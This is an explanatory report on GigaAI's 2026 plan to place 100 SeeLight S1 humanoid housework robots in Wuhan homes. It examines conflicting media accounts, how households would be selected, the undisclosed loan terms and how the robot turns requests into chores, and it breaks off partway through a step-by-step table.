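# The plan to place 100 home humanoid robots in Wuhan households

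## What was announced, and what kind of robot is it?

In June 2026 GigaAI (极佳视界), a Chinese robotics company, announced that it would lend 100 humanoid robots free of charge to ordinary households in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China. The robot is the SeeLight S1, a two-armed machine on wheels that the company built for housework such as heating food, washing dishes and folding clothes. It is humanoid only in its upper body, which is roughly human in shape.

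China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that the trial would start in the third quarter of that year. By 8 June, when the article appeared, the company's WeChat account had received more than 2,000 messages from people eager to sign up. One came from a couple, both 75, who hoped a robot would cook, clean, remind them to take their medicine and chat with them.

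GigaAI said it would choose households to cover different kinds of family, show them how to use the robot and give them a way to report problems. It also said it would collect data from the robot's work, with the users' consent. It had not yet published the full terms, and the June announcement did not specify how long a family could keep its robot. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* reported that GigaAI had said in May that it would first put 100 robots into employee housing near Wuhan's high-tech zones. Those 100 are separate from the ones announced in June, but much of the later coverage treats the two groups as one.

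### The company and its partners

GigaAI is a Beijing company founded in 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Huang Guan, previously headed visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars, according to Dou (2026), in *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*. The company specializes in world models, neural networks that predict or generate what a scene will look like next, and applied them to driving before household robots. *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), a largely promotional account of the company's fundraising by the technology outlet 智东西, reports that its customers include more than 30 carmakers and self-driving firms.

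English-language reports often attribute the plan to Hubei Giga World Robot Co, GigaAI's Wuhan arm. Ye Yun, whom China Daily introduced as the Wuhan firm's vice-president for research and development, holds the same post at GigaAI. The home robots are branded SeeLight (拾光, roughly "gathering up time"). Zhu Zheng is a co-founder and the chief scientist of GigaAI and chief executive of the SeeLight brand, according to a company statement in 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026). Some reports get these details wrong: tech360.tv called Zhu the chief executive of GigaAI itself, and Geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes* dated the company's founding to 2025.

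A public body, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, is also involved. It opened in June 2025 in Optics Valley, Wuhan's technology district, on the initiative of the provincial party committee and government, and a company has run it commercially since September 2025. 人民日报海外版's *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026), a report on a visit by the overseas edition of the People's Daily, describes 3,100 square metres of full-size mock shops, workplaces and homes where trainers put more than a hundred robots through their movements. The center and an industry alliance from the same province joined GigaAI in unveiling the S1 in May. The center had also received the first unit of GigaAI's industrial robot, the Maker H01, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*. China Daily turned to Huang Quanzhou, the center's head of operations, for an outside view of the free household trial, and he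 called it a key transition from laboratories and factories to real households. Huang knows the field well, but he is not an independent source because his center is a partner in the launch.

### The machine

The fullest description of the S1 is in *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026), from a reporter for the state agency China News Service who visited on 5 June. The robot is 1.67 metres tall, with a rounded body, grippers for hands and a wheeled base. It rolls smoothly and almost silently, takes up less than one square metre of floor, and runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge. The reporter could not have checked the battery life during a press visit, so that figure presumably comes from the company, and it may not mean eight hours of lifting and carrying. According to Stuff's *Chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026), GigaAI did not give the robot's weight or strength.

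Wheels suit a flat in most respects. A robot on a broad base stays upright without active balancing, whereas a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, which uses energy, and falls if its motors cut out. In a home, it could fall on someone. *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* (房, 龙 and colleagues, 2026), a long article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports a warning from Sun Tao, a professor at Tianjin University, that a robot of 40 to 45 kilograms that tips over can endanger the family however good its perception and decision-making are. A wheeled robot can also tip if it reaches too far with a heavy load or somebody pushes it hard, and an outsider cannot judge how bad that would be without a published weight.

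In August 2026 GigaAI launched the Maker L01, a two-legged robot for research and competitions that weighs 42 kilograms, has 31 joint motors and can run at four metres a second, jump and do flips, as 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026) reported. Its battery holds 518 watt-hours. To run for eight hours on that, the L01 would have to average about 65 watts, which is very little for a machine that has to hold itself upright. GigaAI was presumably already working on legs when it designed the S1, but it chose wheels for the home robot.

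Because it runs on wheels, the S1 cannot climb stairs, and a raised sill at a bathroom or balcony door may stop it. Its stated footprint of "less than one square metre" is only an upper limit, and a base a full metre across would not fit through an ordinary interior door, so the figure does not show that the robot can get into every room. The flat that the reporter visited was large, at 150 square metres. Zhu said there that the next version would have a chassis 60 per cent smaller in volume, for narrow passages and small homes, and a working range 40 per cent larger, so that it could fetch things from a height of 2.2 metres and wipe windows. Changes of that size suggest that the company considers the present base too bulky for many flats and the present arms too short for high cupboards.

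The hands involve much the same trade-off. A gripper is a clamp with few moving parts to break, and its software mainly controls where it goes and how hard it closes, while a hand with fingers has many joints to coordinate at once. A clamp is usually enough for a microwave door, a plate or the hem of a shirt. It is poor at shifting an object within its own grasp, as a person does when turning a key round or working a cap off a bottle, so the robot must move its whole arm or put the object down and pick it up again. Another robot on show at the innovation center, from the Tianwen series, has a many-jointed hand, which its makers demonstrate on eggs and oranges. This shows a delicate touch, but a padded clamp can also hold an egg. The better argument for fingers is that many household objects, such as zips, small buttons and scissors, are designed for human hands.

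### Why a home is harder than a factory

GigaAI also sells robots to factories. At a toolmaking subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker FAW, its Maker H01 unloads boxes and carries things from one area to another. The boxes are rigid, the job repeats, and the factory can mark out the floor to suit the machine. Ye Yun told 房 and colleagues that a home, by contrast, has no fixed environment or tasks, and that the people who live there have no fixed habits. The table that holds a glass of water today may hold fruit, toys or medicine tomorrow, and children and pets move things around.

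Even a short request to a robot leaves much unsaid. Chen Yingying, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, gave the example of a half-full glass of water at the edge of a table. The robot has to recognize the glass and also infer that it is fragile, that it contains liquid, and that a slight knock may tip it over. Ye extended the example to a request to pass the glass. The robot must locate it in three dimensions, grip it firmly enough to hold it, keep it level if it is full, and let go only once the person has taken hold. People know how to do this from a lifetime of handling things, but a language model that parses the request perfectly may still be unable to carry out any of these steps.

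Soft objects are harder to handle. Cloth changes shape unpredictably as soon as a robot picks it up, so the robot has to keep reassessing what it is looking at and where to hold it. Shenzhen Government Online explains that folding clothes can therefore be harder for a robot than lifting a heavy box.

Housework also consists of many small, different tasks, and training a robot on one may help little with the next. According to the China News Service report, heating food alone involves more than ten steps, including grasping, opening and closing doors, and timing, and each step took over a thousand rounds of training. A factory robot can use such training for years because it repeats the same movement, but a home robot that has learned to heat food still has to learn other chores, such as laundry.

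This difficulty is the main argument for sending out unfinished robots. Language models learned from internet text, but no comparable store of physical experience exists. "We don't have a robot internet yet," Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan told the news agency AFP, in Citizen Digital's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms*. Mavrogiannis thinks that researchers learn more from a robot out in the world than from one kept in the laboratory. A mock kitchen helps, but somebody resets it after each attempt, whereas a real kitchen stays messy. This is a good reason for the developer to send robots out early, but it does not show that the household gets a useful machine in the meantime.

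### Dancing robots and household robots

Chinese humanoids can dance and turn somersaults, but folding a shirt is harder for them. In *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), Zhu says the two kinds of task require fundamentally different capabilities, so success in one is little evidence of success in the other. Dances and flips depend mainly on what Zhu calls the robot's "cerebellum", after the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Engineers can train these skills in simulation through reinforcement learning, a fairly mature method in which the software tries a movement repeatedly and keeps what earns a high score. A household robot depends on the "brain", because it has to take in its surroundings, plan a task, carry it out and go on learning in homes that differ from one another.

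Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls the same puzzle Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec observed in the 1980s that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Li's examples are the board game Go and mathematical problems, which are easy for machines, and grasping objects and folding clothes, which are hard for them. The usual explanation is that people don't notice how much skill picking up a cup takes, because that skill developed through evolution and early childhood, long before they could reflect on it.

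The two accounts do not quite agree. Zhu locates the difficulty in understanding and planning, which GigaAI says are its strengths. Moravec's paradox points at least as much to perception and dexterity, such as the constant adjustment needed to keep a full glass level. Li thinks robots are weak at both, since they also struggle with judgment and reasoning. That seems the safer view, because a robot that plans a task well may still carry it out badly.

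### Is it China's first home robot?

Almost every report calls the S1 a first, but the claims differ. China News Service called it China's first general-purpose robot for the home. Shen and Du, for the state-run Global Times, called it the first general-purpose humanoid to enter real households on a trial basis. 智东西 extended this claim to the whole world without comparing the S1 with any foreign robot. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) attributed a more modest claim to Chinese media, that this is the country's first large-scale trial of such a robot in real homes.

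The word "first" is hard to defend if it describes the product. The Shenzhen company Astribot launched a humanoid in 2024 that it also named S1, and New Atlas' *Humanoid homebot tackles impressive array of household chores* showed the robot making waffles and serving tea. Those were demonstrations, however, not a deployment in people's homes.

A service in Shenzhen is the more serious rival to GigaAI's claim to a national first. On 20 March 2026, two months before GigaAI unveiled the S1, the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) also claimed a national first. It described a robot that arrived at a resident's door with a professional cleaner, then sorted scattered shoes, tidied tabletops and picked up toys. X Square Robot runs a paid service of this kind. When a journalist hired one of its robots for Asia News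 Network's *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, the company said its fleet had worked in nearly 200 homes.

GigaAI's best reply would be that those robots visit for a few hours, mostly tidy, and come with a human worker who, in that journalist's case, did most of the work. The S1 is meant to stay, and to handle food and laundry as well. That is a real difference, but whether the S1 is "general-purpose" depends on what the term means. It qualifies if the term means a robot that does several unrelated chores, since China News Service reported that in early June it could do seven tasks on its own. There is no evidence in the June coverage that it is general-purpose in the stronger sense of doing chores nobody has taught it, and the project's manager said the team was still teaching it to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and put away toys.

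The claim to be first would be both true and meaningful if S1s cooked, did laundry and cleaned unaccompanied in occupied homes before any other Chinese robot did. Reporters saw a model apartment in June. The claim to be first at large scale is easier to defend, because 100 robots that stay with families would go well beyond a fleet that visits by the hour, but it will be true only once the families have the robots.

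## Have the 100 robots reached people's homes?

As of early December 2026, there were no known reports of a robot reaching a family's home under the free household trial, which GigaAI had said would begin between July and September. The company says S1s are working in an apartment complex in Optics Valley, presumably as part of the earlier employee-housing test. It last mentioned them in August, without saying how many there were, and no journalist is known to have seen an S1 in an occupied flat.

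Many June headlines give a different impression because each group consists of 100 robots in Wuhan and journalists have called both home trials.

### Two groups of 100

tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots*, a summary of a late-May South China Morning Post report, gives the original schedule. GigaAI would first put 100 S1s into housing reserved for employees of high-tech industries, starting before the end of May. A pilot in Wuhan households would follow, mainly for families with elderly members, children or pets. Zhu Zheng said in Changjiang Daily, a Wuhan newspaper, that this second step would start in the first half of 2027 at the earliest. humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, which cites the American magazine Fast Company, gives the same two steps and dates. It places the first robots in "employees' homes".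 tech360.tv's fuller wording suggests that these employees are technology workers in general, not just GigaAI's own staff.

In June, the planned date for placing robots with families moved to the third quarter of 2026. China News Service reported on 7 June that the first 100 robots had already entered a community for large-scale testing, and that the team planned to offer 100 free trial places in Wuhan that quarter. No other report separates the two groups so clearly. The report describes what families would get as 名额, meaning a place or a quota, so the trial may not involve another 100 robots. GigaAI could lend families the robots from the workers' housing once the first test ends, though no source mentions such a plan.

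| Date (2026) | Source | Which group | What it reported | Did a reporter see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | tech360.tv | Both | 100 robots to enter technology workers' housing from the end of May; free family trials in the first half of 2027 at the earliest | No, these were plans |
| Late May | humanoid.guide | Both | The same two steps and dates | No, these were plans |
| 7 June | China News Service | Both | First 100 already in a community; 100 free places for families in the third quarter of 2026 | The reporter tried a robot in one flat on 5 June, but does not describe seeing the hundred |
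| 7 June | Shen and Du | Both | First 100 in "household testing"; trials to open to real households in the third quarter | No, they retold the China News Service report and interviewed Zhu |
| 7 June | eWeek | Merged | 100 robots deployed in household environments | No, it drew on other media |
| 8 June | China Daily | Free household trial | 100 robots to go to ordinary households from the third quarter | No, this was a plan |
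| 15 June | Stuff | Merged | 100 robots to start work in homes later in the year | No, it drew on other media |
| 15 June | 智东西 | Unclear, probably the employee-housing test | An order for 100 robots for real homes, with operation at scale from the third quarter | No, this was the company's account |
| 25 August | 中华网 | Probably the employee-housing test | S1 at work in the Optics Valley apartments, with no number given | No, this was the company's own text |

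### How a housing community became "homes"

Only one row of the table is based on a journalist's visit, and that visit was to a model apartment. The China News Service reporter described it only as an apartment in Optics Valley. Shen and Du, who retold the story in Global Times the same day, called it a model apartment and added that two S1s were working there. They reported that the robots had learned their chores in less than a month of training on the site. If the training took most of that month, it began before GigaAI unveiled the S1 on 20 May, and so before the employee-housing test was due to start. The apartment would then be a demonstration site, separate from the hundred placements.

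The visit is good evidence that the S1 exists and can do some chores in a furnished flat where it has practised, but not evidence about the other robots. The claim that a hundred of them had entered a community appears in one unsourced sentence of the China News Service report and most likely came from the company.

That sentence then changed from outlet to outlet. In the Chinese report, the robots enter a 社区, a residential community or neighbourhood. Shen and Du wrote that they had "entered household testing". eWeek, which relied on Global Times and China Daily, wrote that they were deployed "into household environments" and put "Into Homes" in its headline, although its article describes them operating in model homes. All three articles are dated 7 June, and none names a household that had received a robot.

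Stuff made the opposite mistake a week later. It also described a single group of 100, but said the robots would start work only later in the year. Its reporter looked for the S1 on GigaAI's website and found only the Maker H01, a similar-looking industrial robot. The missing page means little, since a company may present a new consumer brand elsewhere, but it left foreign journalists with almost nothing to check the story against.

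The user complaints in the June coverage do not show that S1s had reached anyone's home. Shen and Du mention media reports of users who found robots slow at tidying and folding, and eWeek repeats the complaints as though they were about the S1. The original wording refers to users of robots' "housekeeping services", which sounds more like the cleaning robots that people hire by the visit in Shenzhen.

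### What is known about the employee-housing test

The company's own accounts are hard to reconcile. The first hundred robots had supposedly begun large-scale testing by 7 June. But on 15 June 智东西 reported, in an article on the company's fundraising, that the S1 had won the country's first order for 100 units for real homes, and that operation at scale would begin in the third quarter.

It is unclear which group this order covers. Families who borrow a robot for free do not place an order, so the customer is more likely to be an organization, perhaps the one that runs the workers' housing. 智东西 does not name the customer. If the order is for the employee-housing test, there are two ways to reconcile it with the earlier report. The robots may have arrived by early June for testing (测试) and been due to begin regular operation (运营) in the summer. Alternatively, only some may have arrived, and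 the figure of a hundred described the size of the project. The first explanation is consistent with both statements as written and fits the May schedule, which had the robots moving in at the end of that month. The second remains possible because nobody outside the company has published a count.

GigaAI's next statement came on 25 August, in a promotional text on 中华网 about its new partnership with Red Star Macalline, a chain of furniture malls. The company said the S1 had this year entered the "real community" of the Optics Valley apartments (光谷之寓) and started work in real home settings. The text does not call the complex workers' housing, but the location and timing match the test announced in May, and no other S1 placement in a Wuhan housing complex is known. The company also called SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in the home, but gave no number of robots, flats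 or residents. It would be strange for an advertisement to leave out such figures if a hundred robots really were at work.

It is also unclear whether anybody lives in the flats. In a separate project in Beijing, robots entered a residential community without moving in with tenants. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Robots Move into Talent Apartments in Beijing* (2026), published one day after GigaAI's text, describes two apartments in the AI Genesis Community, in Haidian district, that the operators had turned into sites for collecting training data. Human trainers there guided robots through washing cups, preparing meals and making beds. The apartments were designed for residents, so one could truthfully describe the project in much the same words that GigaAI used in Wuhan.

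Technology workers may well be living with the robots in the Optics Valley flats, as the May announcement implied, and none of this proves that the flats are empty. Whether they are occupied greatly affects what the test can show, because in an empty flat staff decide what lies on the floor and when the robot works, and nobody is asleep in the next room. If a hundred households had been living with S1s since June, the coverage would probably have included at least one resident, but none of these reports quotes one.

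### When were families supposed to get theirs?

The May reports put the free household trial in the first half of 2027 at the earliest. Every June account that gives a date puts it in the third quarter of 2026, at least three months and possibly nearly a year earlier.

GigaAI may have brought the trial forward because thousands of people were writing to ask for a robot, but no source reports a change of plan. The May coverage may also have been wrong. Both English accounts from that month are second-hand, and tech360.tv's passed through two newspapers. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because Fast Company may have relied on the same Changjiang Daily article.

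The June reports allow a third explanation, which is that the May and June dates refer to different stages of the project and so do not conflict. China News Service reported that the team would open 100 places for application in the third quarter. China Daily wrote that the project would begin then, and Zhu told Shen and Du that trial programmes would "be opened to real households". All three statements would be true if, for example, GigaAI invited applications in September, spent the autumn choosing families and inspecting their flats, and delivered the first robots in early 2027. However, Zhu also said that opening the trials would let the company test and refine the robot in real-world conditions, which suggests that opening them meant putting robots in homes, not just taking applications.

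The date given in June is better evidence of the company's intentions because it is more recent and comes from Zhu's interview and from reporters who spoke to the company directly. It also makes better commercial sense. The May coverage also reports a June 2027 target, which tech360.tv says is for a lower hardware price and humanoid.guide says is for sale in shops. A family trial starting in January 2027 would leave about five months to find and fix faults before then, while one starting in the third quarter of 2026 would leave eight to eleven months.

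Most of the sources are consistent with GigaAI having placed some S1s, and perhaps all of the first hundred, in technology workers' housing around the beginning of June 2026, and having planned to open a separate trial to ordinary families between July and September. It remains uncertain how large the first group was, whether residents were present, and whether the July to September date was for applications or deliveries.

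### The third quarter and after

GigaAI's text of 25 August appeared more than halfway through the quarter in which the family trial was to begin. It is about bringing robots closer to the home, and it describes the furniture malls as an intermediate step where shoppers could meet a robot before having one at home. It does not mention the 100 free places. If GigaAI had been recruiting families that month, or had just finished, it would probably have said so in this text, so the trial had probably not begun by then.

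There are no known reports from September to early December 2026 that GigaAI had recruited families, delivered a robot to one, or postponed or cancelled the trial. The company was still active. Yicai Global's *China's GigaAI Opens General World Model Lab in Beijing* (2026) reported on 12 October that GigaAI had opened a laboratory for world models, the first to be recognized by a provincial-level government in China.

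The lack of reports is weak evidence that deliveries have not started. People applied through GigaAI's account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and the company could have chosen families and arranged deliveries there without a public announcement. General search engines cover WeChat poorly, and a short item in a Wuhan newspaper is also easy to miss. But GigaAI usually publicizes good news, including three rounds of funding and a visit to a furniture company's headquarters. The first delivery to an ordinary family would be much bigger news than any of these, so a delay is more likely than an unannounced start.

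The successor to the S1 seems to be late as well. Zhu told Shen and Du in June that GigaAI would launch the SeeLight S2 in the third quarter. 智东西 gave the same date and added that reservations for a "founder's edition" for real households would open at the same time. There is no known report of a launch. The lack of reports is stronger evidence of a delay here than it is for the trial, because a company can run a trial quietly but would have trouble taking reservations for a product it hadn't publicized.

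GigaAI did release other products that summer. On 21 August 香港商報 reported the launch of the Maker L01, the two-legged robot for research and competitions. A day later, 网易's *极佳视界发布GigaBrain-0.7，开源第一！颠覆性首创System-3+双塔体系* (2026) reported a new version of GigaBrain, the company's family of models for controlling robots. In the roadmap that 智东西 published in June, GigaBrain-1 was due in the third quarter. Version 0.7 came out with less than six weeks of the quarter left, which suggests that the software was behind schedule too, although the company could still have released version 1 before the end of September.

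If GigaAI decided to wait for the S2's smaller base before sending robots to families, a delay in the S2 might explain a delay in the family trial. However, China Daily linked the trial to the S1, and the company has not announced a switch to the S2.

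## How are households chosen, and what are they offered?

China News Service reported in June that the free household trial would be open to Wuhan families with older people, children or pets. Zhu Zheng told China Daily that GigaAI would select participants on the principle of "reflecting real-life households and covering diverse family structures". The company has not explained how it would apply that principle to choose the 100 families, whether by quotas, by lottery or at its own discretion.

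The sources also differ on how strict the rule is. Taken literally, it excludes younger adults who live alone without a pet and working couples with no children, older relatives or pets, although Huang Quanzhou of the innovation center counts two-income households among the main sources of demand for home robots. Zhu described it more loosely to Shen and Du, saying the trials would open to real households, "including" those with elderly residents, children and varying needs. Oneindia, an Indian news site whose article follows the May schedule, wrote that such families might get priority. The China News Service wording is probably closest to what the company meant, since its reporter spoke to the project's manager in Wuhan, but a household outside the three categories cannot tell whether to apply.

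GigaAI has not given an age at which a person counts as older. A family would qualify with either a fit 65-year-old who cooks for the grandchildren or an 85-year-old who cannot get out of bed alone, though the two need very different things from a robot. The company also has not said whether applicants must hold a Wuhan household registration or only live in the city, or whether tenants need their landlord's permission.

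### More than 2,000 messages

By 8 June, would-be participants had sent more than 2,000 messages, or over twenty for each of the 100 robots. A family's chance of getting one could be much better or much worse than that ratio suggests, because the messages were not applications. They were free to send, and people wrote before they knew how long the loan would last or who would pay for damage. Some may have written twice, may live outside Wuhan or may not meet the eligibility rule. If half of 2,000 writers qualified and a quarter of those lost interest after reading the terms, 750 families would remain and about one in seven or eight would get a robot. But the count also predates any formal call for applications, which could attract more families. Wuhan has more than 13 million people, and if 20,000 families applied, the odds would fall to one in 200.

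China Daily describes three of the messages. A working woman, exhausted from looking after two children and her elderly parents, wanted more time with the children. The 75-year-old couple, who live without any help, wanted assistance with cooking and medicines. Another woman, whose two dogs and two cats constantly mess up her home, was curious whether a robot would really make life easier. The three messages cover children, older people and pets, so someone at the newspaper or the company may well have picked them to match the eligibility rule. They are not evidence of what the typical writer wants.

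These examples show why choosing households is difficult. The families who would gain most from a finished robot may be the least able to test one still in development. Somebody has to watch it, clean up its spills and report faults. The exhausted mother has little time for that, and the couple who already struggle with the cleaning may not manage it either. The pet owner seems the easiest tester of the three, so a company that wanted a smooth trial would choose more people like her.

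### How selection affects the results

People who write to a robot company to ask for a robot are probably keener on new technology than their neighbours, more patient with its faults and less bothered by cameras in the living room. Families who would never accept such a machine will not apply, so even if nearly every participant were happy to have one at home, that would reveal little about Wuhan families in general. The effect of this self-selection on the robot's measured performance is harder to predict. Enthusiasts may make its tasks easier by phrasing their requests carefully and clearing the floor beforehand, but overworked parents may also apply, and cluttered homes would make those tasks harder.

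The company's own choices could matter more. The S1's base is probably too bulky for many smaller flats, so the company has a practical reason to prefer large ones like the one it showed to journalists. Placing the S1 only where it fits would be sensible, but the results would then apply only to large flats. Tidy homes close to the engineers in Optics Valley would also be convenient. Families with connections to GigaAI or its partners would be easy to recruit and less likely to complain to a journalist.

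Some companies openly select sympathetic users. Figurobot offered 1,000 of its small desktop humanoids free to developers, content creators and other enthusiasts. It told applicants it would judge how well their vision fitted its "co-creation philosophy". This is a reasonable way to find collaborators, but it reveals little about how the product suits everyone else. Zhu's principle of choosing varied families is better for a household test, provided the company also chooses varied homes.

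With only 100 places, however, choosing a wider variety of households leaves fewer of each kind. The table below is an invented example of how GigaAI might spread the places over three sizes of flat and four types of household.

| Size of flat | Older people only | Children only | Pets only | More than one of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 m² | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| 80 to 120 m² | 10 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 45 |
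| Over 120 m² | 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

The groups range from four to 15 homes. If a fault affected one home in ten, a sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal it, but there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that it would appear in none of the five small flats with a mixture of children, older people and pets. GigaAI might then conclude that the robot copes well in crowded small homes when the fault had been missed by chance. Splitting the homes again, for instance by whether the bathroom has a raised sill, would leave two or three in some groups.

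Each robot would attempt many chores, so the company could collect thousands of attempts from 100 homes. These would be very useful for finding faults that occur everywhere, such as a gripper that drops wet plates. They would not make up for a small number of homes, because a kitchen's layout stays the same between attempts, and a hundred failures in one narrow kitchen are evidence about only that kitchen.

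China's industry and civil affairs ministries require larger trials in a separate pilot of elder-care robots, which runs from 2025 to 2027. Their notice, *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, requires developers of home-care robots to test at least 200 units in at least 200 households for at least six months. No source places the Wuhan trial in this pilot, and the S1 is a general household robot, so the requirement probably does not apply to it. The requirement is still a useful comparison for any claim that the S1 suits older people. In the example above, at most 50 of the 100 homes would have an older resident, a quarter of the number the ministries require.

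GigaAI could make a sample of 100 much more informative at little expense. It could group the eligible applicants by type of flat and family, draw lots within each group, and publish how many people applied and why it turned families down. It would also need to count the families who gave up. If 30 of the 100 families returned the robot in the first month and the company surveyed only the other 70, the survey would make the robot look better than it was.

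### The terms of the loan

No application form or household agreement for the free household trial is known to have been published between the June announcement and early December 2026. The company's promotional text on 中华网 in August, its latest known statement about the S1, contains neither. The company may have drafted terms that only selected families will see, so "not found" in the table means only that no public version is known.

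| Term | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the household | Published | The trial is free. GigaAI has not mentioned a deposit or said who pays for electricity and supplies |
| Length of the loan | Not found | The June coverage gives a quarter for the start and no end date |
| Guidance | Partly published | The company promises "necessary usage guidance", without saying whether staff would visit |
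| Feedback channels | Partly published | The company promises them, with no response times |
| Repairs | Not found | Huang mentions maintenance only as something the trial would help to explore |
| Damage to the home or the robot | Not found | No rule on who pays |
| Injury | Not found | No statement on compensation |
| Insurance | Not found | No insurer or policy named |
| Withdrawal | Not found | No notice period for the family or the company |
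| Who keeps the robot | Partly published | The Chinese word 试用, "trial use", implies that the family returns it. No source mentions an option to buy |

The length of the loan affects both the families and the results. People may forgive a slow robot in the first week, when it is a novelty, but find it irritating by the second month. Ye Yun told China Daily that the S1 keeps learning and becomes smarter with daily use. Testing that claim in a family's own home would require a loan of several months, which would fit poorly with the company's schedule. If the first families received robots in January 2027, a six-month loan would last into July, past the June 2027 target for cheaper hardware or retail sales that the May coverage reported.

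The rules on damage matter most to families of modest means. Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, told China News Service that a single humanoid still costs more than ordinary families can easily afford. A free loan could become very expensive if a child knocked the robot over and the agreement made the parents pay for it. The robot could also ruin a floor or break a television. A careful applicant would want the company to agree in writing, before the robot arrived, to cover both kinds of damage, except perhaps when it was deliberate. Injury also raises questions of legal liability that a private agreement may not settle.

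The repair terms may be missing simply because the plan is unfinished. Huang said the free trial would help to explore a commercial model covering maintenance and after-sales service, which suggests that in June the partners had not yet decided how to provide them. Households would need to know how long repairs take. The robot's weight has not been disclosed, but if it is too heavy for an older couple to move, a broken one could be in their way until an engineer arrived.

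A right to withdraw would protect a family that disliked the robot and make participation more clearly voluntary, including the consent to data collection that the company says it will seek. The company's right to end the loan needs limits too. A couple who came to depend on the S1 for meals or reminders could lose that help at short notice if GigaAI recalled it for an upgrade, moved it to another family or ran short of money. They would do well to keep their other arrangements in place, though none of this is a reason to refuse a robot.

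### How the employee-housing test differs

Nobody has described an application process for the employee-housing test. 房 and colleagues reported that the S1 formally entered the Optics Valley apartments on 31 May for testing in real home settings. They published a photograph from GigaAI whose caption calls the place "future talent apartments". In China, talent apartments are housing that a city, company or other body reserves for skilled workers. The caption makes it more likely that the complex GigaAI mentioned in August is the workers' housing in the May announcement.

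In such a complex, the landlord or manager can decide which flats take part, and the flats may share a few standard floor plans. That makes it a good place to start, because engineers can try one fix in many similar rooms, but a much weaker test of whether the robot can cope with different homes. Most tenants are presumably of working age, so a hundred flats there might include few of the grandparents and small children whom the free household trial is meant to reach.

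The business arrangement may also differ. If the body that runs the workers' housing placed the roughly 100 orders that Dou reported in June, its contract would probably cover repairs, replacements and damage, since a business paying for a hundred machines has reason to insist on those terms and the bargaining power to get them. A family borrowing one robot for free has much less bargaining power.

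But the housing operator need not be a customer. *为了更好走进真实世界 机器人"安家"社区人才公寓* (2026), a report by Beijing Daily, says that a local collective enterprise lent the two training flats in Beijing to the AI company Shengshu Technology. The manager who brokered the deal presented it as a way to get more value from collectively owned property, and the article does not mention the enterprise buying any robots. GigaAI may have a similar deal in Wuhan, in which case the orders came from somebody else.

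房 and colleagues wrote that the S1 would move in batches into the homes of 住户 (residents) from the third quarter. This could mean ordinary Wuhan families, but the article mentions no free places and has just described the Optics Valley complex, so it may well mean the tenants there. They would then receive a robot through their housing without having asked GigaAI for one, so it matters whether they can refuse. A tenant whose landlord or employer had arranged the test might find it awkward to say no, even with a consent form to sign. GigaAI has not published the terms for those tenants either.

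## How does the robot turn a spoken request into a finished chore?

On 5 June 2026 the China News Service reporter in the Optics Valley flat asked an S1 to fetch some bread and then heat chicken wings in the microwave. The food reached the table in under eight minutes. GigaAI has not published an account of the software that ran on that robot, but its staff have described the main stages in interviews, and its researchers have published papers on models that the S1 probably uses in some form. In outline, the robot keeps a map of the flat, one part of the software breaks the request into small steps, and another turns camera images into a second or two of movement at a time, checking the scene again after each burst.

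### Learning the flat

When an S1 first enters a home, it scans the rooms to make a 3D map and locates the furniture. Without the map, the robot could not find a microwave that is out of sight when the person speaks. GigaAI has not said which sensors the robot uses for the scan. Robots usually build such a map by driving around while a laser or depth camera measures the distance to nearby surfaces. They match each set of measurements to the previous one to work out how far they have moved. Object-recognition software then labels the objects on the map, for example by identifying a box shape on the counter as a microwave.

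If somebody moves the table and the map goes out of date, the user can say "relearn the environment" (重新学习环境), and the robot updates its map within a few minutes, without a visit from an engineer. Ye Yun, however, told China Daily that the robot re-perceives its surroundings in real time when furniture is rearranged. Both accounts could be true, depending on the size of the change. The cameras can show a chair in the way, or a plate ten centimetres from its usual place, without a stored map. But if the microwave has moved to another room, the robot may drive to the old spot and find nothing. Somebody in the household would then have to realize that the map was out of date and remember the command.

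The command, as described, updates the positions of objects. It presumably does not teach the robot to use a new appliance, so the robot could fail to open a replacement microwave with a push-button door even if the map showed the microwave correctly. The June visit could not test any of this, because the robots had already trained in that flat.

### From the request to the table

The two main accounts of the demonstration differ on what the robot was asked to do. In the first-hand report, the journalist named both foods and the microwave. Shen and Du, who retold the story, quoted the command as "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast", which would leave the robot to choose the food and decide how to heat it. The first-hand version is more reliable, and it describes an easier task.

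China News Service named only a few of the steps in heating food, so the table below is a reconstruction. It starts at the kitchen counter, where Shen and Du say the robot collected the food.

| Step | What the robot has to work out | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the counter | A clear route, and a stopping place within reach of the food | It stops too far away |
| 2. Find the wings | Which object matches the words | It chooses the wrong plate |
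| 3. Grasp the plate | Where the rim is and how hard to grip | The plate tips |
| 4. Carry it to the microwave | How to turn and drive with the plate level | Food slides off |
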